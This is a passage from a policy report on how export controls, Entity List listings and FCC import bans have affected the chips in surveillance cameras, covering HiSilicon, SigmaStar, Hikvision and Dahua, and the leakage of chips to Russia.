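
Since then BIS has mostly changed who can buy chips above the threshold. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began to consider licences for China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them, for chips that score less than 21,000 and stay below a limit on memory speed. Nvidia's H200 qualifies. In November, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the places that need a licence. It also formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide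 licensing scheme that the Biden administration had written but nobody had enforced. Neither change moved the 4,800 threshold.

### The one item rule that touches cameras

The AI chip rules do affect camera chips at the factory. In January 2025 BIS told foundries, the companies that manufacture chips to other firms' designs, to presume that any logic chip made on a 16-nanometre process or finer is a restricted data-centre chip. The foundry can drop the presumption if a designer that BIS trusts attests to the chip's score. Otherwise the foundry or an approved packaging company, which puts the finished silicon into its casing, can confirm that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

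Any camera chip falls well below the 30-billion-transistor limit. A 16-nanometre process fits roughly 30 million transistors into a square millimetre, so a camera chip of 30 square millimetres has about 900 million. Reaching 30 billion would take 1,000 square millimetres of silicon, more than standard chip factories can print as one chip.

A Chinese designer of camera chips can still use a foreign foundry, but only with the right paperwork and packaging company. The November 2026 rule removes some of these routes for designers based in countries that need a licence for AI chips, including China. Designers who use older 22- or 28-nanometre processes, as many do for cheap cameras, avoid these requirements because the presumption doesn't apply to them.

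### October 2019: the camera makers go on the list

Any export control on a type of item that covered cameras would also have covered phones, so the US government restricted particular buyers instead. On 7 October 2019 it announced that it would add eight Chinese companies and 20 police bodies to the Entity List, according to the Security Industry Association's *U.S. Commerce Department Places Restrictions on Chinese Video Surveillance and AI Firms*. The companies included Hikvision, Dahua and three face recognition firms, SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu. The police bodies were the Xinjiang regional public security bureau, 18 city and county bureaus under it, and an institute. The Commerce Department said it was listing them for their part in repression, mass arbitrary detention and high-technology surveillance of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities.

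These listings apply regardless of how sensitive the product is, as the law firm WSGR explained in a note to clients. An American company can sell a chip that scores 8 to a toy maker in Shenzhen without a licence, but needs one to sell the same chip to Hikvision. It also needs a licence to supply Hikvision with software, including updates and bug fixes for products Hikvision already owns. BIS refuses nearly all applications for these licences.

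Investors expected American suppliers to suffer. Ambarella lost more than 11% of its share value after the announcement, and Hikvision accounted for a high-teens percentage of its revenue, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Security industry reels from blacklisting of Hikvision, Dahua* (2019). Hikvision's business was worth roughly $40 million a year to Ambarella. Ambarella's total revenue fell by only about 2.5% in its next financial year and rose by almost half the year after.

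Hikvision said the decision punished it even though it had spent a year talking to American officials and had hired a former US ambassador to advise it on human rights. Dahua said the listing lacked "any factual basis". ONVIF, the industry body that sets standards for connecting different makers' cameras and recorders, suspended both companies' access to members-only material, so they could not submit new products for certification.

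Neither company depended much on American chips. IPVM opened several cameras for *How To See If Your Camera Uses Huawei Hisilicon Chips*. A mid-range Hikvision model contained an Ambarella chip from 2015, and Hikvision's newer DeepinView line used Intel's Myriad processor, but many of its other cameras ran on HiSilicon chips. Months before the listing, a Hikvision executive had told reporters that its chips were ordinary commercial parts and that most of the suppliers were in China. The company was also stockpiling, and the value of its inventory roughly doubled during 2019 to more than RMB 11 billion.

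The listing of Hikvision and Dahua also did not cover every chip that a foreign factory makes with American equipment. A chip designed in Xiamen and manufactured in Taiwan could generally still go to Hikvision without an American licence. BIS reserved a much stricter rule, which covered such chips, for Huawei.

### How the Huawei rules emptied the chip market

HiSilicon's chips once went into 70% of network cameras and 90% of recorders, according to Huang's *Opportunities explode in AI SoC for security equipment and devices*, a Chinese trade press article. Its customers included foreign brands such as Hanwha Techwin of South Korea. HiSilicon only designs chips, and it relied on foundries, mainly Taiwan's TSMC, to make the advanced ones.

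Huawei went on the Entity List in May 2019, but HiSilicon could still send its designs to TSMC. In May 2020 BIS closed that route by requiring a licence for chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with American equipment or software, which practically every foundry uses. BIS widened the rule in August, and TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei in mid-September.

HiSilicon then sold what it had in stock. At the end of 2020 it still had about 30% of the market for network camera chips, by Huang's figures, ahead of three other Chinese companies, SigmaStar (25%), Fullhan (17%) and Ingenic (12%). Reuters, citing other research firms, put HiSilicon's share of the surveillance chip market at 60% in 2018 and 3.9% in 2021. These estimates come from different sources and don't measure quite the same thing, but they are all consistent with a collapse in HiSilicon's share.

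Camera makers bought about 143 million network camera chips in 2020, by Huang's count, so the fall in HiSilicon's share from 70% to 30% meant finding other suppliers for about 57 million chips a year. This was fairly easy for low-end chips. SigmaStar and Fullhan had released chips in 2019 that could replace HiSilicon's popular Hi3516DV300, as could Rockchip's RV1109 and RV1126. SigmaStar's revenue more than doubled in 2021.

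Powerful chips were harder to replace. Huang describes a severe shortage of them, which Chinese suppliers could not fill in 2021. The shortage probably contributed, along with the pandemic, to the chip price rises of 2020 and 2021. It is the best evidence that export controls can slow the spread of AI cameras, but the effect was small. Shipments of AI camera chips kept growing fast during the shortage, and the makers who went without were those who wanted the most capable hardware.

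HiSilicon returned to the camera chip market within about three years. Reuters reported in September 2023 that it had started shipping new surveillance chips, made in China, to camera manufacturers that year. A camera chip is much easier to make than a phone processor, and American limits on chip-making machines mainly cover the most advanced processes. The Hi3516CV610 followed in 2024. By then HiSilicon's old customers had other suppliers, led by SigmaStar.

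The 2020 rules were meant to harm Huawei, and they hurt its phone business for years. In cameras, they shifted chip sales from Huawei to several other Chinese designers. As a result, a foreign government worried about Chinese camera chips can no longer point to one dominant supplier.

### The makers' sales, before and after

The figures below come from the two companies' annual reports, in billions of renminbi.

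| | 2018 | 2019 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hikvision revenue | 49.8 | 57.7 | 81.4 | 92.5 |
| Hikvision net profit | 11.4 | 12.4 | 16.8 | 12.0 |
| Dahua revenue | 23.7 | 26.1 | 32.8 | 32.2 |
| Dahua net profit | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 2.9 |

Hikvision's revenue rose by 86% between 2018 and 2024, and Dahua's by 36%. Hikvision's growth did slow, from about 25% a year between 2015 and 2018 to an average of 11% a year after that. This could be used to argue that the controls worked, since Hikvision might have sold more without the listing.

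The slowdown doesn't fit that explanation very well. Growth had already dropped to 19% in 2018, before the listing, and was strongest in 2021, two years after the listing. The weak years came later, and the weakness was in China, where Hikvision's sales to public bodies fell from about RMB 19 billion in 2021 to about RMB 13 billion in 2024, while a property slump had left local governments short of money. A shortage of parts would have hurt sales both in China and abroad, but Hikvision's main business abroad grew from about RMB 14 billion in 2018 to about RMB 26 billion in 2024.

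The product range also grew, most recently with the 2025 recorders that search video by typed description. Hikvision replaced the American chips in its cameras without an obvious loss of function.

The listing probably hurts Hikvision's data centres more than its cameras. Its early AI products used Nvidia processors, and a company that trains large models wants thousands of them. Chinese AI processors and rented computing power can fill part of the need, though this takes time and money. The effect would be slower progress on video-search features rather than fewer cameras installed, and it is hard to measure from outside the company.

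### Tiandy, the Xinjiang subsidiaries and Sophgo

In December 2022, BIS also listed Tiandy, a Tianjin camera maker with customers in Iran, for its role in the repression of Uyghurs and for helping Iran's Revolutionary Guard obtain American goods. Tiandy had advertised recorders with Intel processors, and Intel said it had stopped doing business with the company. The control worked as intended, at least for the American part, but a recorder can run on another company's processor, and Tiandy's cameras didn't need Intel's.

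In March 2023 BIS blacklisted five Hikvision subsidiaries in Xinjiang, which Wang lists in *US adds Hikvision subsidiaries from Xinjiang to its trade blacklist*. One was in the regional capital, Urumqi, and the other four were named after counties around Hotan, in the south, where most people are Uyghur. BIS also confirmed that it can list a company on the ground of protecting human rights worldwide alone. Officials had already cited human rights in 2019, but the change made it easier to list a company whose products posed no military threat.

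The *Financial Times* reported in December 2024 that Hikvision had ended the five subsidiaries' contracts with local governments, years after the subsidiaries had built the systems. The listing may have prompted this, since the contracts embarrassed a company with foreign customers. Also that December, BIS listed Uniview, another large camera maker, over surveillance of Uyghurs and the general population.

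Sophgo designs AI processors for servers and small vision chips for cameras. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying it after a chip that TSMC had made for Sophgo turned up in a Huawei AI processor, though Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed Sophgo along with 15 other entities, and its camera chips fell under the control because Sophgo made them. *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025), the BIS announcement, accuses Sophgo and similar companies of advancing Beijing's plans to make its own advanced chips. It mentions facial recognition surveillance only as one of several uses of advanced computing that worry the US government.

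### Subsidiaries that nobody listed

The five Xinjiang subsidiaries needed their own entries because, at the time, listing a parent company did not automatically cover its subsidiaries. A listed company could set up a new subsidiary, and exporters could sell to it unless they knew the goods would end up with the parent.

BIS tried to end this in September 2025 with its Affiliates Rule. The rule extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which one or more listed parties hold a combined stake of at least 50%, directly or indirectly, according to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025). The US Treasury had applied a similar 50% test to its financial sanctions for years.

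The rule was in force for about six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security suspended it for a year on 10 November 2025, as part of a trade deal with China. In November 2026, the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. Until then, the law firm Fenwick notes, the restrictions cover only the entities and addresses on the lists.

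The suspension shows that BIS will trade such rules for commercial concessions, which is a problem for anyone who sees the camera listings as a human rights measure. Even in force, the rule would not cover some obvious targets. Ezviz, Hikvision's brand of home cameras and doorbells, became a separate publicly traded company in 2022, and Hikvision kept 48% of the shares. The rule would cover Ezviz only if other blacklisted companies held another 2%.

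### Faces, police forces and the word "covert"

In July 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed rules that addressed surveillance more directly. The rules would have added a category of "foreign-security end users", covering police and intelligence services in certain countries, and restricted what Americans could do to support them (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). They would also have added face recognition to the list of crime-control goods. Kelley Drye's *BIS Proposes New Rule on Facial Recognition Systems* (2024) describes this part as a control on systems particularly designed for mass surveillance and crowd scanning. The control would not have covered systems that unlock a phone or a door.

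BIS does not appear to have adopted the proposal. Adopting it would have had a modest effect on the equipment described here, because a vision chip is not a face recognition system and a general-purpose camera is not designed for scanning crowds, even if it can capture faces. The rule would have mattered for American companies that sell face-matching software to police forces or train their officers.

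Article 5 of the European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation restricts some surveillance exports according to how they may be used. A company needs permission to export a cyber-surveillance product that is not on any control list if its government tells it that the product may be used for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. A company that learns this through its own checks on the buyer must tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require permission.

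A product counts as cyber-surveillance only if it is specially designed for covert surveillance of people through data from information and telecommunications systems. Spyware and phone interception tools fit this definition, but a camera on a lamp post is in plain sight and collects light rather than data from those systems. In guidance published in October 2024, the European Commission said that video surveillance systems that film people in public places fall outside the definition. Software that recognises faces in stored video can fall inside it if the maker designed it for covert use.

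Campaigners had wanted the EU regulation to cover more. In 2020, while the EU was still negotiating it, Amnesty International reported that a French company, now part of IDEMIA, had sold face recognition to Shanghai's police and that cameras from Sweden's Axis were part of city surveillance projects in China. The companies had needed no export licences, and most of those sales would probably not need one today.

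### What American companies had already sold

In September 2025 the Associated Press (AP) published an investigation into American sales to China's police, based on leaked emails and databases and on corporate and government documents. The article, carried by Fortune (2025), reported that American companies "to a large degree designed and built" China's surveillance state over 25 years. It said they sold billions of dollars of technology to the police, the government and surveillance companies despite repeated warnings from Congress and the press.

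The most detailed evidence concerns IBM. *Takeaways from AP's investigation*, from the Associated Press, cites leaked emails showing that IBM's agents in China sold i2, software that finds links between people, to the Xinjiang police, the Ministry of State Security and many other police units during the 2010s. Landasoft, a former IBM agent, later built its own policing software for Xinjiang. AP also reported that IBM worked on a national policing system with Huadi, a Chinese defence contractor, and that Dell advertised a computer with "all-race recognition" on Chinese social media in 2019.

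IBM called any dealings it may have had with Chinese government agencies "old, stale interactions". It said it knew of no current abuse of the older systems and that any misuse was outside its control. It also said it had ended its relationship with Landasoft in 2014 and later barred sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet. Nvidia said it doesn't make surveillance systems or software and doesn't work with the police in China. In 2022 it had posted that two Chinese surveillance firms used its chips, for patrol drones and for recognising people by their walk, but it told AP that those relationships had ended. Dell said it carefully checks that its sales comply with export rules. Huadi did not respond. Most of the companies that answered said they had followed the law.

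That defence is probably true in most cases, because very little of what they sold was on a control list. Servers, databases, hard drives and link-analysis software are ordinary commercial goods. The Xinjiang police went on the Entity List only in October 2019, more than two years after officials began using their platform to send people to camps.

AP's broadest claim goes too far for cameras, because Chinese companies built most of them, with chips that came mainly from HiSilicon. The claim holds up much better for the central databases and the software that searches them, which did the most damage in Xinjiang. American companies had more influence over these systems than they ever had over the camera chip, and for most of the years in question no American rule required a licence to sell the databases or search software.

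## Why is it hard to control where a vision chip is used?

Some companies that build SigmaStar's chips into their products are on the US Entity List. They buy the chips through distributors, and SigmaStar's American lawyers advise that these sales break no US law, because the chips don't come from the United States and contain too little controlled American technology for the restrictions to apply.

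To enforce a stricter law, governments would have to find out which chips end up in police systems, and most of the companies that make and sell a chip don't know where it ends up.

### From the foundry to the street

SigmaStar designs its chips and pays other companies to make them. Its two largest foundries, both headquartered in Taiwan, take three to five months to turn a design into finished silicon wafers. A packaging company then takes another three to nine weeks to cut up the wafers, seal each chip in its casing and test it. Distributors order only six weeks ahead, so SigmaStar has to start production of most chips before a distributor orders them and long before anyone buys the camera. At that point, a foundry usually can't find out what a chip will be used for.

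Distributors brought in 93% of SigmaStar's revenue in 2025, and five of them accounted for 88%. They own the chips once they accept delivery, but they may sell only to customers that SigmaStar has approved, within an assigned region, and must update SigmaStar on those customers every week. SigmaStar's engineers also spend months helping each new customer design the chip into a product. The company has a little over 400 customers of this kind worldwide, so it knows quite well who builds its chips into cameras.

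The chip maker knows much less about who buys the cameras. A camera maker sells to wholesalers, installers and other brands that put their own name on the case.

| Who handles the chip | What they know | What they usually don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry | Who designed it, its size and transistor count | What product it will go into |
| Distributor | The camera maker, the size of the order | Who will buy the cameras |
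| Chip designer | The camera maker, the type of product | Who will buy the cameras |
| Camera maker | The camera's features, the first buyer | The street, unless it bids for the project itself |
| Wholesaler or other brand | The installer | Often, whose chip is inside |
| Installer | The street, the owner, the recorder | What the owner will do with the video later |
| Police | The watchlist and the database | |

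The people who know the most about how a vision chip will be used are at the end of the supply chain, and the chip is already inside a camera when it reaches them. The chain is shorter for large projects. Huawei, for example, sold Uganda's police a whole surveillance system and knew who would run it. Controls on sellers are therefore more practical for large contracts than for small purchases, such as a police force buying a few dozen cameras at a time from a local shop.

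### The price of a check

SigmaStar shipped more than 449 million chips between 2023 and 2025, or about 150 million a year. If a clerk who earns $30 an hour spends half an hour checking a buyer, the check costs $15, the price of six vision chips.

SigmaStar could spend $5,000 a year investigating each of its 400 customers for about $2 million, or half a percent of its revenue. That is a trivial expense for a camera maker that orders 100,000 chips. Checking the shops that buy the cameras would be too expensive, because there are a great many of them and one that buys ten cameras has bought only $25 worth of chips. SigmaStar can therefore afford to check only the camera makers, and a camera maker's name reveals little about the final use.

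Government inspectors also have too many chips to check. American export officers carried out just over 1,400 checks on foreign buyers in 60 countries in fiscal 2024, according to a bill reproduced on congress.wiki. Even if all of those checks had been on SigmaStar's chips, each would have had to cover more than 100,000 chips. BIS, which employs these officers, had 585 funded positions that year, according to GAO, Congress's auditor.

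### Changing a camera's job

A buyer can sign an honest declaration that a camera is for traffic and change its use a year later. A technician can send a compact face-recognition model to a thousand cameras over an ordinary network connection, provided the cameras' chips can run it. Often the police don't need to change the cameras, because they can add servers to run the face recognition instead, as they did in Hong Kong.

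SigmaStar gains from making its chips as flexible as possible, because a designer that had to make a separate chip for each use would sell fewer of each at a higher price. It is developing one high-end chip for robots, cars and household devices under the slogan "one chip, multi-use". It is also developing a recorder chip that will handle 32 video streams, let users search pictures by typed description, and go into home products as well.

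SigmaStar has no access to the data on its chips after it sells them, so it would learn of a change of use only from news reports.

### Other suppliers

If SigmaStar stopped selling chips, camera makers would need about 53 million replacements a year, based on 2024 sales. Its rivals sold 75 million AI camera chips that year, so they would have to raise their output by about 70%. Camera makers would also have to redesign their products, because the software for one company's chip doesn't run unchanged on another's.

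The disruption could easily last a year, but probably not much longer, because cheap camera chips don't need the newest factories. Foundries in Taiwan, mainland China, South Korea, Japan and Germany can make chips on 22- or 28-nanometre processes. When US rules forced HiSilicon out of most of the market in 2020, the makers of low-end cameras found other suppliers fairly easily.

### Western chips in Russian missiles

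The best evidence on how commodity chips get past export controls comes from the war in Ukraine. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, the US, the EU, Japan and other governments restricted exports to Russia of 50 types of goods that its arms industry needs, including integrated circuits and digital cameras. Many of the chips are also used in cars and kitchen appliances.

Foreign components kept reaching Russia despite export controls. Ukrainian officials had logged 2,797 of them in Russian weapons by February 2024, and 72% were of US origin, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024). The Kyiv Independent found that some of the Western parts in Russian drones dated from 2024 and 2025, well after the controls began.

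A Western manufacturer sells chips to a distributor, which sells them to an unsanctioned trader, often in Hong Kong or mainland China. The trader sells them to a Russian importer, which supplies an arms factory. CEPA's *Western chips power Russia's war* describes buyers who order small batches for supposedly industrial or consumer use, and manufacturers who lose track of the chips after the first distributor. Russian engineers also reportedly pull chips out of imported dishwashers and refrigerators.

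Many of the chips never pass through the home country of the company that sells them. StateWatch's *At least $200M worth of microchips, military and dual-use equipment reached Russia* counts more than 7,600 shipments of products from the Swiss company STMicroelectronics through Hong Kong in two years. They were worth $80.2 million, and most came from factories in Malaysia, China and Morocco. The average shipment was worth about $10,500, which would buy 4,200 vision chips, enough for every camera in the first phase of Uganda's police network.

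Inspectors catch little of this traffic. Commerce Department OIG (2026), the department's internal watchdog, reports that US officers verify less than 1% of the items exported to China and Hong Kong each year after they arrive. Choosing the right shipments could make up for so few checks, but in a separate audit of the Russia controls, the same office found weaknesses in how BIS chose high-risk shipments, recorded its findings and followed up on violations. Trade statistics don't solve the problem either, because Western countries sell so many of these goods to Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates that Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, considered it unrealistic to separate the legal trade from re-exports to Russia.

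Police forces can get cameras much more easily than Russian arms makers can get chips. The arms makers need particular American and European chips that are hard to replace, while the largest sellers of vision chips are Chinese and need no licence from Washington. Police can also usually buy finished cameras openly. Even a control as broad as the one on Russia would therefore stop fewer vision chips, unless China joined it.

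### Lower thresholds and distributor checks

One proposed remedy is to lower the performance threshold for AI chips until it covers the chips in cameras. The world bought about 1.56 billion chips with AI accelerators for phones, cars and other devices in 2024, and only 8% of them went into security cameras. If every licence covered 10,000 chips, licensing them all would take 156,000 applications a year. BIS handled about 45,000 applications in 2024 for everything it controls.

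Phone and car makers would bear the cost of a licensing rule, which would mostly stop the wrong companies. American chip designers such as Ambarella and Qualcomm would need licences, but SigmaStar would not unless the US extended its law to such foreign chips. A government that wanted cameras could buy Chinese ones, or use slower chips and analyse the video on a server.

Checks by distributors are more promising because there are so few large distributors. A substantial part of Ambarella's revenue comes through one distributor, according to Quiver Quantitative's *Risk Factors Dashboard*. A sudden order for 10,000 vision chips without any engineering help would look odder than a similar order for the generic processors that go to Russia.

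The Senate inquiry found that none of the four US chipmakers (AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments) audited all its distributors every year. The subcommittee recommended yearly audits and pointed out that banks already have to track money, which is even more interchangeable than chips. The comparison is imperfect because banks can see money move between accounts, but there are no further records of a chip once it leaves a distributor.

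Yearly audits would cost large chip companies little and would stop careless sales to known bad buyers. A determined government would get around them by setting up a new trading company or buying cameras that already contain the chips. The audits would also need to be backed by law. SigmaStar already knows that some of its customers are on the Entity List, and it still sells to them because it is allowed to.

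### Licensing the police system

Governments could leave the chips unrestricted and require a licence to export a finished surveillance system to a police force or intelligence agency. The seller of such a system knows the buyer, and there are few sales to license. Beraja and colleagues counted about 117 international sales of surveillance AI a year. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, licensing all of them would add less than 3% to the applications BIS handles.

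Such a rule would cost the makers of doorbells and vacuum cleaners nothing. It could cover the face-matching software, the control room, the training and perhaps the loan, which matter more to the result than the chip. It would stop some Western companies from selling, including European ones whose camera sales the EU's current rules leave out. Chinese firms made only 15% of the sales in that study, so the US, Europe, Japan and Israel would together have many sales to license.

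Controls are again weakened because buyers can go to other suppliers. Chinese firms sell complete systems and are especially strong in less democratic countries. A government could also split a project into separate contracts for cameras, servers and "smart city" software, or have a private company run the network on its behalf. Officials enforcing the controls would have to decide when a collection of ordinary equipment becomes a police system, and sellers would have an incentive to argue that theirs hadn't.

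### Locked cameras

A technical remedy is to make cameras that run only approved software. The camera maker computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, of each program or neural network and signs the hash with a secret key. The chip holds a matching public key that nobody can change. When the camera loads a file, the chip computes the hash again and checks it against the signature. If anyone has altered even one number in the network, the hashes differ and the chip does not run it.

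Much of the hardware for locking cameras exists. SigmaStar is developing a low-end camera chip with TrustZone, a technology from the processor designer Arm that isolates part of the processor. The aim is to protect cameras from hackers, which is a good reason to lock them regardless of the effect on surveillance.

Locking cameras to software signed by their makers would stop a local police officer or a hacker from loading an unapproved face recogniser. It would also stop a researcher from loading a program to count cucumbers, and an owner from updating a camera whose maker has gone bankrupt. Makers would have to guard their signing keys for as long as the cameras were in use.

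Locking a chip to signed networks does little against a government. A signature proves who approved a network, not how the owner will use it. The same face recogniser can identify family members at the door or search for a dissident, depending on whose photographs are on the list. A state can order a domestic camera maker to sign any network it wants, and a foreign maker may agree to do the same to win a contract. If the camera sends out video, the police can also run the recognition on a server, without using the locked chip.

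### Pressure further upstream

Every vision chip depends on design software, licensed processor designs and a foundry, and fewer companies supply these than make cameras. For this reason, a market study commissioned by SigmaStar calls export controls the "most significant existential threat" to a company in SigmaStar's business.

American companies dominate chip design software. In May 2025 several of them said that BIS had told them to stop supplying China, and in July they said it had withdrawn the order. SigmaStar says that most of what it uses needs no export licence for a Chinese company that isn't on the Entity List, and that it could find alternatives. Its licences for other companies' processor designs generally last forever or renew automatically, so a cutoff would affect new designs more than existing chips. The Wire China reports that Arm withheld its most advanced design, Neoverse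 V, from Chinese companies after the US rules of October 2022. But Neoverse V is for servers, and a camera needs only a small Arm core. Designers can also switch to RISC-V, an open processor standard that requires no licence.

Foundries offer a stronger means of control. SigmaStar's two largest foundries and two largest memory suppliers are all headquartered in Taiwan, and together they received 72% of its spending on supplies in 2025. If all four refused its orders, SigmaStar would be in serious trouble. But the suppliers would lose about RMB 1.4 billion ($195 million) a year in sales, and makers of baby monitors and dashcams would lose their chips along with companies that supply the police.

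SigmaStar has prepared for something like this. It runs what it calls a "dual track" supply chain, choosing mainland Chinese or overseas suppliers for each order based on where the customer wants the chip made and delivered. It does this partly because some customers care about a chip's country of origin, but the arrangement would also reduce the effect of an embargo. Judging by the Taiwanese share of its purchases, the domestic track is probably still smaller, although Taiwan's foundries also have factories on the mainland.

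Hygon, a Chinese designer of server processors, had a similar but milder experience. Law.asia's *Impact of foreign semiconductor export restrictions on domestic listing* reports that the Entity List affected Hygon's foundry services, design software and processor licences to varying degrees. Hygon told regulators that its foundries could complete their existing agreements and that it would work with several foundries.

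The most serious risks in the study involve chips for self-driving cars and advanced robots. A company that lost access to modern foundries might have to go back to older processes, and its chips would be larger and use more power. That would be a handicap in a car, but a lamp post camera running on mains electricity could still use such a chip.

Upstream pressure would also require agreement between governments that don't fully agree. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *FY 2025 Annual Report* acknowledges that US and allied controls still differ in some areas, especially on chipmaking equipment and its components. It would be hard to persuade Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands to tighten their controls because of a $2.50 camera chip.

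### What a leaky control can still do

Export controls can be worth having even when some restricted goods get through. Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) found in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* that Russia's imports of the restricted goods fell by more than half in value and have not recovered, even though its war industry needs more of them. China's share of these imports rose from about 25–30% to 75% or more, and by 2025 Russia was paying Chinese sellers about four times what their other customers paid. Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions* reports that Russia spent 76% more on Chinese ball bearings in 2024 than in 2021 but received 13% fewer, so the price roughly doubled.

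Higher chip prices would barely affect camera networks, because chips are a tiny part of their cost. These prices would probably also rise less than those of other goods. Russia paid close to 300% extra for computerised machine tools, which few countries make, while its extra cost for integrated circuits was among the smallest.

A better argument for controls is that they cause delay. A year's wait for new chips or servers matters if courts, legislators or voters can use that time to intervene. Campaigners in Serbia held off live face recognition through two attempts to legalise it. In a country without independent courts, the delay mostly just postpones the system.

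Listing a company also carries a stigma with foreign customers, which may be why Hikvision eventually ended its subsidiaries' contracts in Xinjiang.

BIS penalties have also grown, from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, according to Torres Trade Law. The maximum fine is $374,000 per violation or twice the value of the sale, as Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* reports, and officials consider that too low. But it is high relative to small sales of cheap chips. A trader who makes a 10% profit on $25,000 worth of chips earns $2,500, so even a 1-in-150 chance of the maximum fine would, on average, wipe out the profit. On a $2.5 million order, the chance would have to be 1 in 20. Fines only deter traders who have something to lose, though, and a shell company in Hong Kong can close before it is fined.

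Banks are harder to replace than traders. Indian sales to Russia of one group of restricted goods, mainly electronic components, rose from $10 million or less in a typical month of 2023 to $137 million in August 2024. In July the US Treasury had reportedly warned India's banks that they could face sanctions for handling payments for such sales, and by September the sales had dropped to $7 million. Risinger and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the warning.

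SigmaStar kept selling to customers on the Entity List, but it ended all dealings with another customer after the US Treasury put that company on its main sanctions list in October 2024. The Treasury's list bars Americans from almost any business with those on it, and foreign companies that ignore it risk losing access to dollar payments. Putting a camera maker as large as Hikvision on the list would work much better than controlling chips, but it would also leave the shops, schools and homeowners who already own the company's cameras without repairs or security updates.

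## What can import bans and limits on use achieve?

On 22 October 2026 the United States blocked a dashboard camera because it contained HiSilicon's Hi3516CV610, the chip from the example of the woman in the red coat. American regulators feared that China could use equipment with Huawei technology to spy on Americans. They were not trying to protect pedestrians from their own police, who could record them just as well with an American camera.

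Import bans keep foreign equipment out of a country. Protecting people from their own authorities requires limits on use, such as a law against live face recognition or a rule that a judge must approve each search.

### How the United States closed its market

Congress first restricted purchases by the federal government itself. According to the FCC, section 889 of a defence law passed in August 2018 limited federal agencies' purchases of Chinese video and telecoms equipment, naming Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. The purchasing ban took effect in August 2019, and a year later the restrictions extended to federal grants and to contractors that used the equipment. Local governments could still buy it with their own money, and in 2021 TechCrunch and IPVM reported that at least 100 counties, towns and cities had bought from the listed camera makers.

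The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates radio and telecoms. Its power extends to cameras because electronic devices emit radio waves, and most need its authorisation before anyone can import or sell them. The FCC also keeps the Covered List, a public list of equipment and makers that Congress or a security agency has judged a national security risk. It put the five companies on the list in March 2021 and stopped authorising their covered equipment in November 2022.

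The ban covers all telecoms and video equipment from Huawei and ZTE, but covers equipment from Hikvision and Dahua only when it is used for public safety, government buildings, critical infrastructure or other national security purposes. To get a new model approved for restaurants, for example, Hikvision would need an FCC-approved plan to keep it from being used for those purposes.

The FCC has never approved such a plan. In *Hikvision USA, Inc. v. FCC* (2024), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the ban but struck down the FCC's definition of "critical infrastructure" as too broad. The FCC would not review any plans without a definition, so the ruling helped prolong the period in which a ban on four uses blocked every new Hikvision and Dahua model.

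Older models stayed on sale. In October 2025 the FCC (2025) gave itself the power to stop those sales, and it used that power in June 2026.

| Measure | What it stopped | What it left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement ban, 2019 | Federal purchases | Purchases by anyone else, until the 2020 extension |
| FCC order, November 2022 | Authorisation of new models | Sales of models already authorised |
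| FCC notice, June 2026 | Import and marketing of older models for the listed uses | Sales to homes and shops, and cameras already installed |
| Component rule, July 2026 | Authorisation of devices containing a listed maker's chips | Chips from makers not on the list |

The FCC's June decision, in *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology* (2026), went against many small dealers. One told the FCC that Hikvision accounted for all of its revenue, and another had $500,000 of Hikvision inventory. Twenty-two of the comments followed the same template, probably the sample letter that Hikvision had given its dealers in *Important Notice to Our Partners* (2026), with blanks for their inventory and revenue. The FCC replied that lost sales did not outweigh national security, and it refused to exempt spare parts or phase in the ban.

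The ban on sales for critical infrastructure had to wait for a new definition of that term, which the FCC adopted in July in *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026). The draft published three weeks earlier borrowed a definition from the USA PATRIOT Act and dropped the phrase "connected to", which the court had found overbroad.

### The rule on chips

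The July order also closed what the FCC calls the "component part loophole". Previously, a company outside the Covered List could get a camera authorised even if it contained a HiSilicon chip. The FCC now refuses any device with a "logic-bearing" component, broadly a part that processes data, if it would refuse the same device made by the component's maker. HiSilicon belongs to Huawei, whose video equipment the FCC bans for every purpose, so the FCC now refuses any new camera with a HiSilicon chip.

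The rule took effect on 13 October 2026. Nine days later, the FCC used it for the first time to ban the dashboard camera and a wireless video transmitter (Smalley, 2026, *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei*). The FCC quoted HiSilicon's marketing, which describes the chips as "designed for the surveillance market" and mentions built-in face detection. Tom's Hardware's *FCC issues first bans under new chip-level rule* identifies the chip as the Hi3516CV610.

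This is the first American rule to catch a cheap vision chip in practice, which the export controls never did. Import rules are easier to enforce because a regulator can refuse a finished product until someone states whose chip is inside, and can open the case to check. Export officials usually have no finished product to inspect.

The rule will probably have little effect on what cameras can do. The maker of the blocked dashcam can redesign it around another company's chip. SigmaStar, the largest supplier, is not on the Covered List, so a doorbell with a SigmaStar chip can still enter the country if its maker isn't listed either. The FCC could go further by listing foreign-made cameras, whoever makes them. Since December 2025 it has done this for drones and routers, with some exceptions.

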